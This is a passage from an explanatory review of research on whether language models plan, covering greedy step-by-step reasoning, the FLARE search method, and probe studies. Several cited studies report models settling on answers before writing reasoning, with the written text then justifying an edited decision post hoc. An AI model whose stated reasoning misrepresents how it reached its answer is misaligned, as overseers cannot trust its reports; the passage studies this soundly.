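These experiments also do not show what reinforcement learning contributes, since Jacopin's models had only been pretrained. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning might encourage planning. During pretraining, the model always receives the correct text so far. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the next input still contains "an", so the mistake has little effect on what follows. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words and can miss the reward if it prepares poorly.

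### Greedy choices over long horizons

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, it may choose each step only because that step looks good at the time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that this is how step-by-step reasoning usually works. They describe it as a greedy policy,

$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_a \hat u(s,a)$$

where $\hat u$ scores an action without simulating what follows. Suppose one action earns 3 points and leads nowhere, while another earns 1 point and makes 10 more available. A policy that scores only the next reward takes the 3 points, but looking one step further reveals that the other action is worth 11.

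The researchers tested two versions of LLaMA (8 and 70 billion parameters), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on questions that require following a chain of links through a database of facts. "Beam search" below keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by their scores so far. FLARE, the researchers' own method, uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate continuations and carries their results back to the first step.

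| Method | Correct on the CWQ questions | Fell into a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The accuracy figures are averages over the four models and two agent frameworks. A trap is an action with a high immediate score and a poor outcome. When the researchers forced every method to take the correct first step, the differences in accuracy disappeared, which is good evidence that early greedy choices cause many of the failures.

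Wang and colleagues also prove that a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly, and that beam search doesn't fix this. But they prove it by choosing an environment in which the scores are misleading. If the score $\hat u$ were the Q function of the best policy, a greedy choice would be optimal. Reinforcement learning pushes a model's choices in that direction because it rewards steps for their eventual results.

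The experiments provide little evidence about reasoning models, because the four language models tested are older and didn't receive DeepSeek-R1's kind of training, and a single-step policy doesn't write out two routes and compare them. In a separate test on household tasks in a text-based simulator, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time. FLARE, which uses explicit search, reached 77.8%, and an agent that relied on prompting alone reached 61.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the trained agent's skill to planning done during training, which would make it amortised planning. The result shows that such training can nearly match explicit search on these tasks, but it doesn't show whether the agent compares alternatives as it writes.

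### Whether the written reasoning decides the answer

Several recent studies suggest that models often settle on an answer before they start writing, in which case the alternatives in their text are not a search. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of instruction-tuned models just before the reasoning began. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the activations along the probe's direction often changed the answer.

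Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in reasoning models that decide whether to call a tool. A probe could decode the decision early, in some cases before the first reasoning token. Editing the activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

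These edits show that the early state affects the answer, but they don't rule out that the text does too. The edit may bias what the model writes, and the biased text may then produce the answer. The text would then be part of the cause, even though researchers could predict the answer before the model wrote the text. To separate the two effects, they would have to change the early state while keeping the text fixed.

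How early a model reaches its answer also depends on the question. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), the answer "Canberra" can be read inside Gemma-3-4B-it at the end of the question, before the model has written the intermediate step "Australia". A network can link two facts like these in one pass, but the answer to a long calculation can emerge more gradually. In a test described in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of a school-level maths problem and asked for the answer. Fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available after the first step, and accuracy rose gradually with each further step.

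A piece of reasoning can contain both useful and redundant text. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a reasoning model was to give each answer after every written step. Typically the model moved between guesses and then, often in one step, became confident of an answer that later text didn't change. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The checks that a model writes after this point can't decide its answer, even if they read like a careful comparison.

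Written search is therefore most likely to count as planning when the network can't solve the problem in one pass and the search takes place before its answer is fixed. Even then, gradual progress toward an answer doesn't show that the model compares alternatives, because a single step-by-step calculation would look the same.

Researchers could test directly whether a model's written evaluations guide its choice of plan by editing one of them. In the number puzzle, they could change the first result from 24 to 17, cut the text at that point and let the model continue. If the evaluations guide its choice, the model should now accept the first plan. Researchers would have to cut the text because *The Last Word Often Wins* found that a model given a finished chain of reasoning tends to copy the stated answer and ignore the steps. The test should also use a harder puzzle, since a model that can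 add 5 and 7 and double the result in one pass may notice the mistake.
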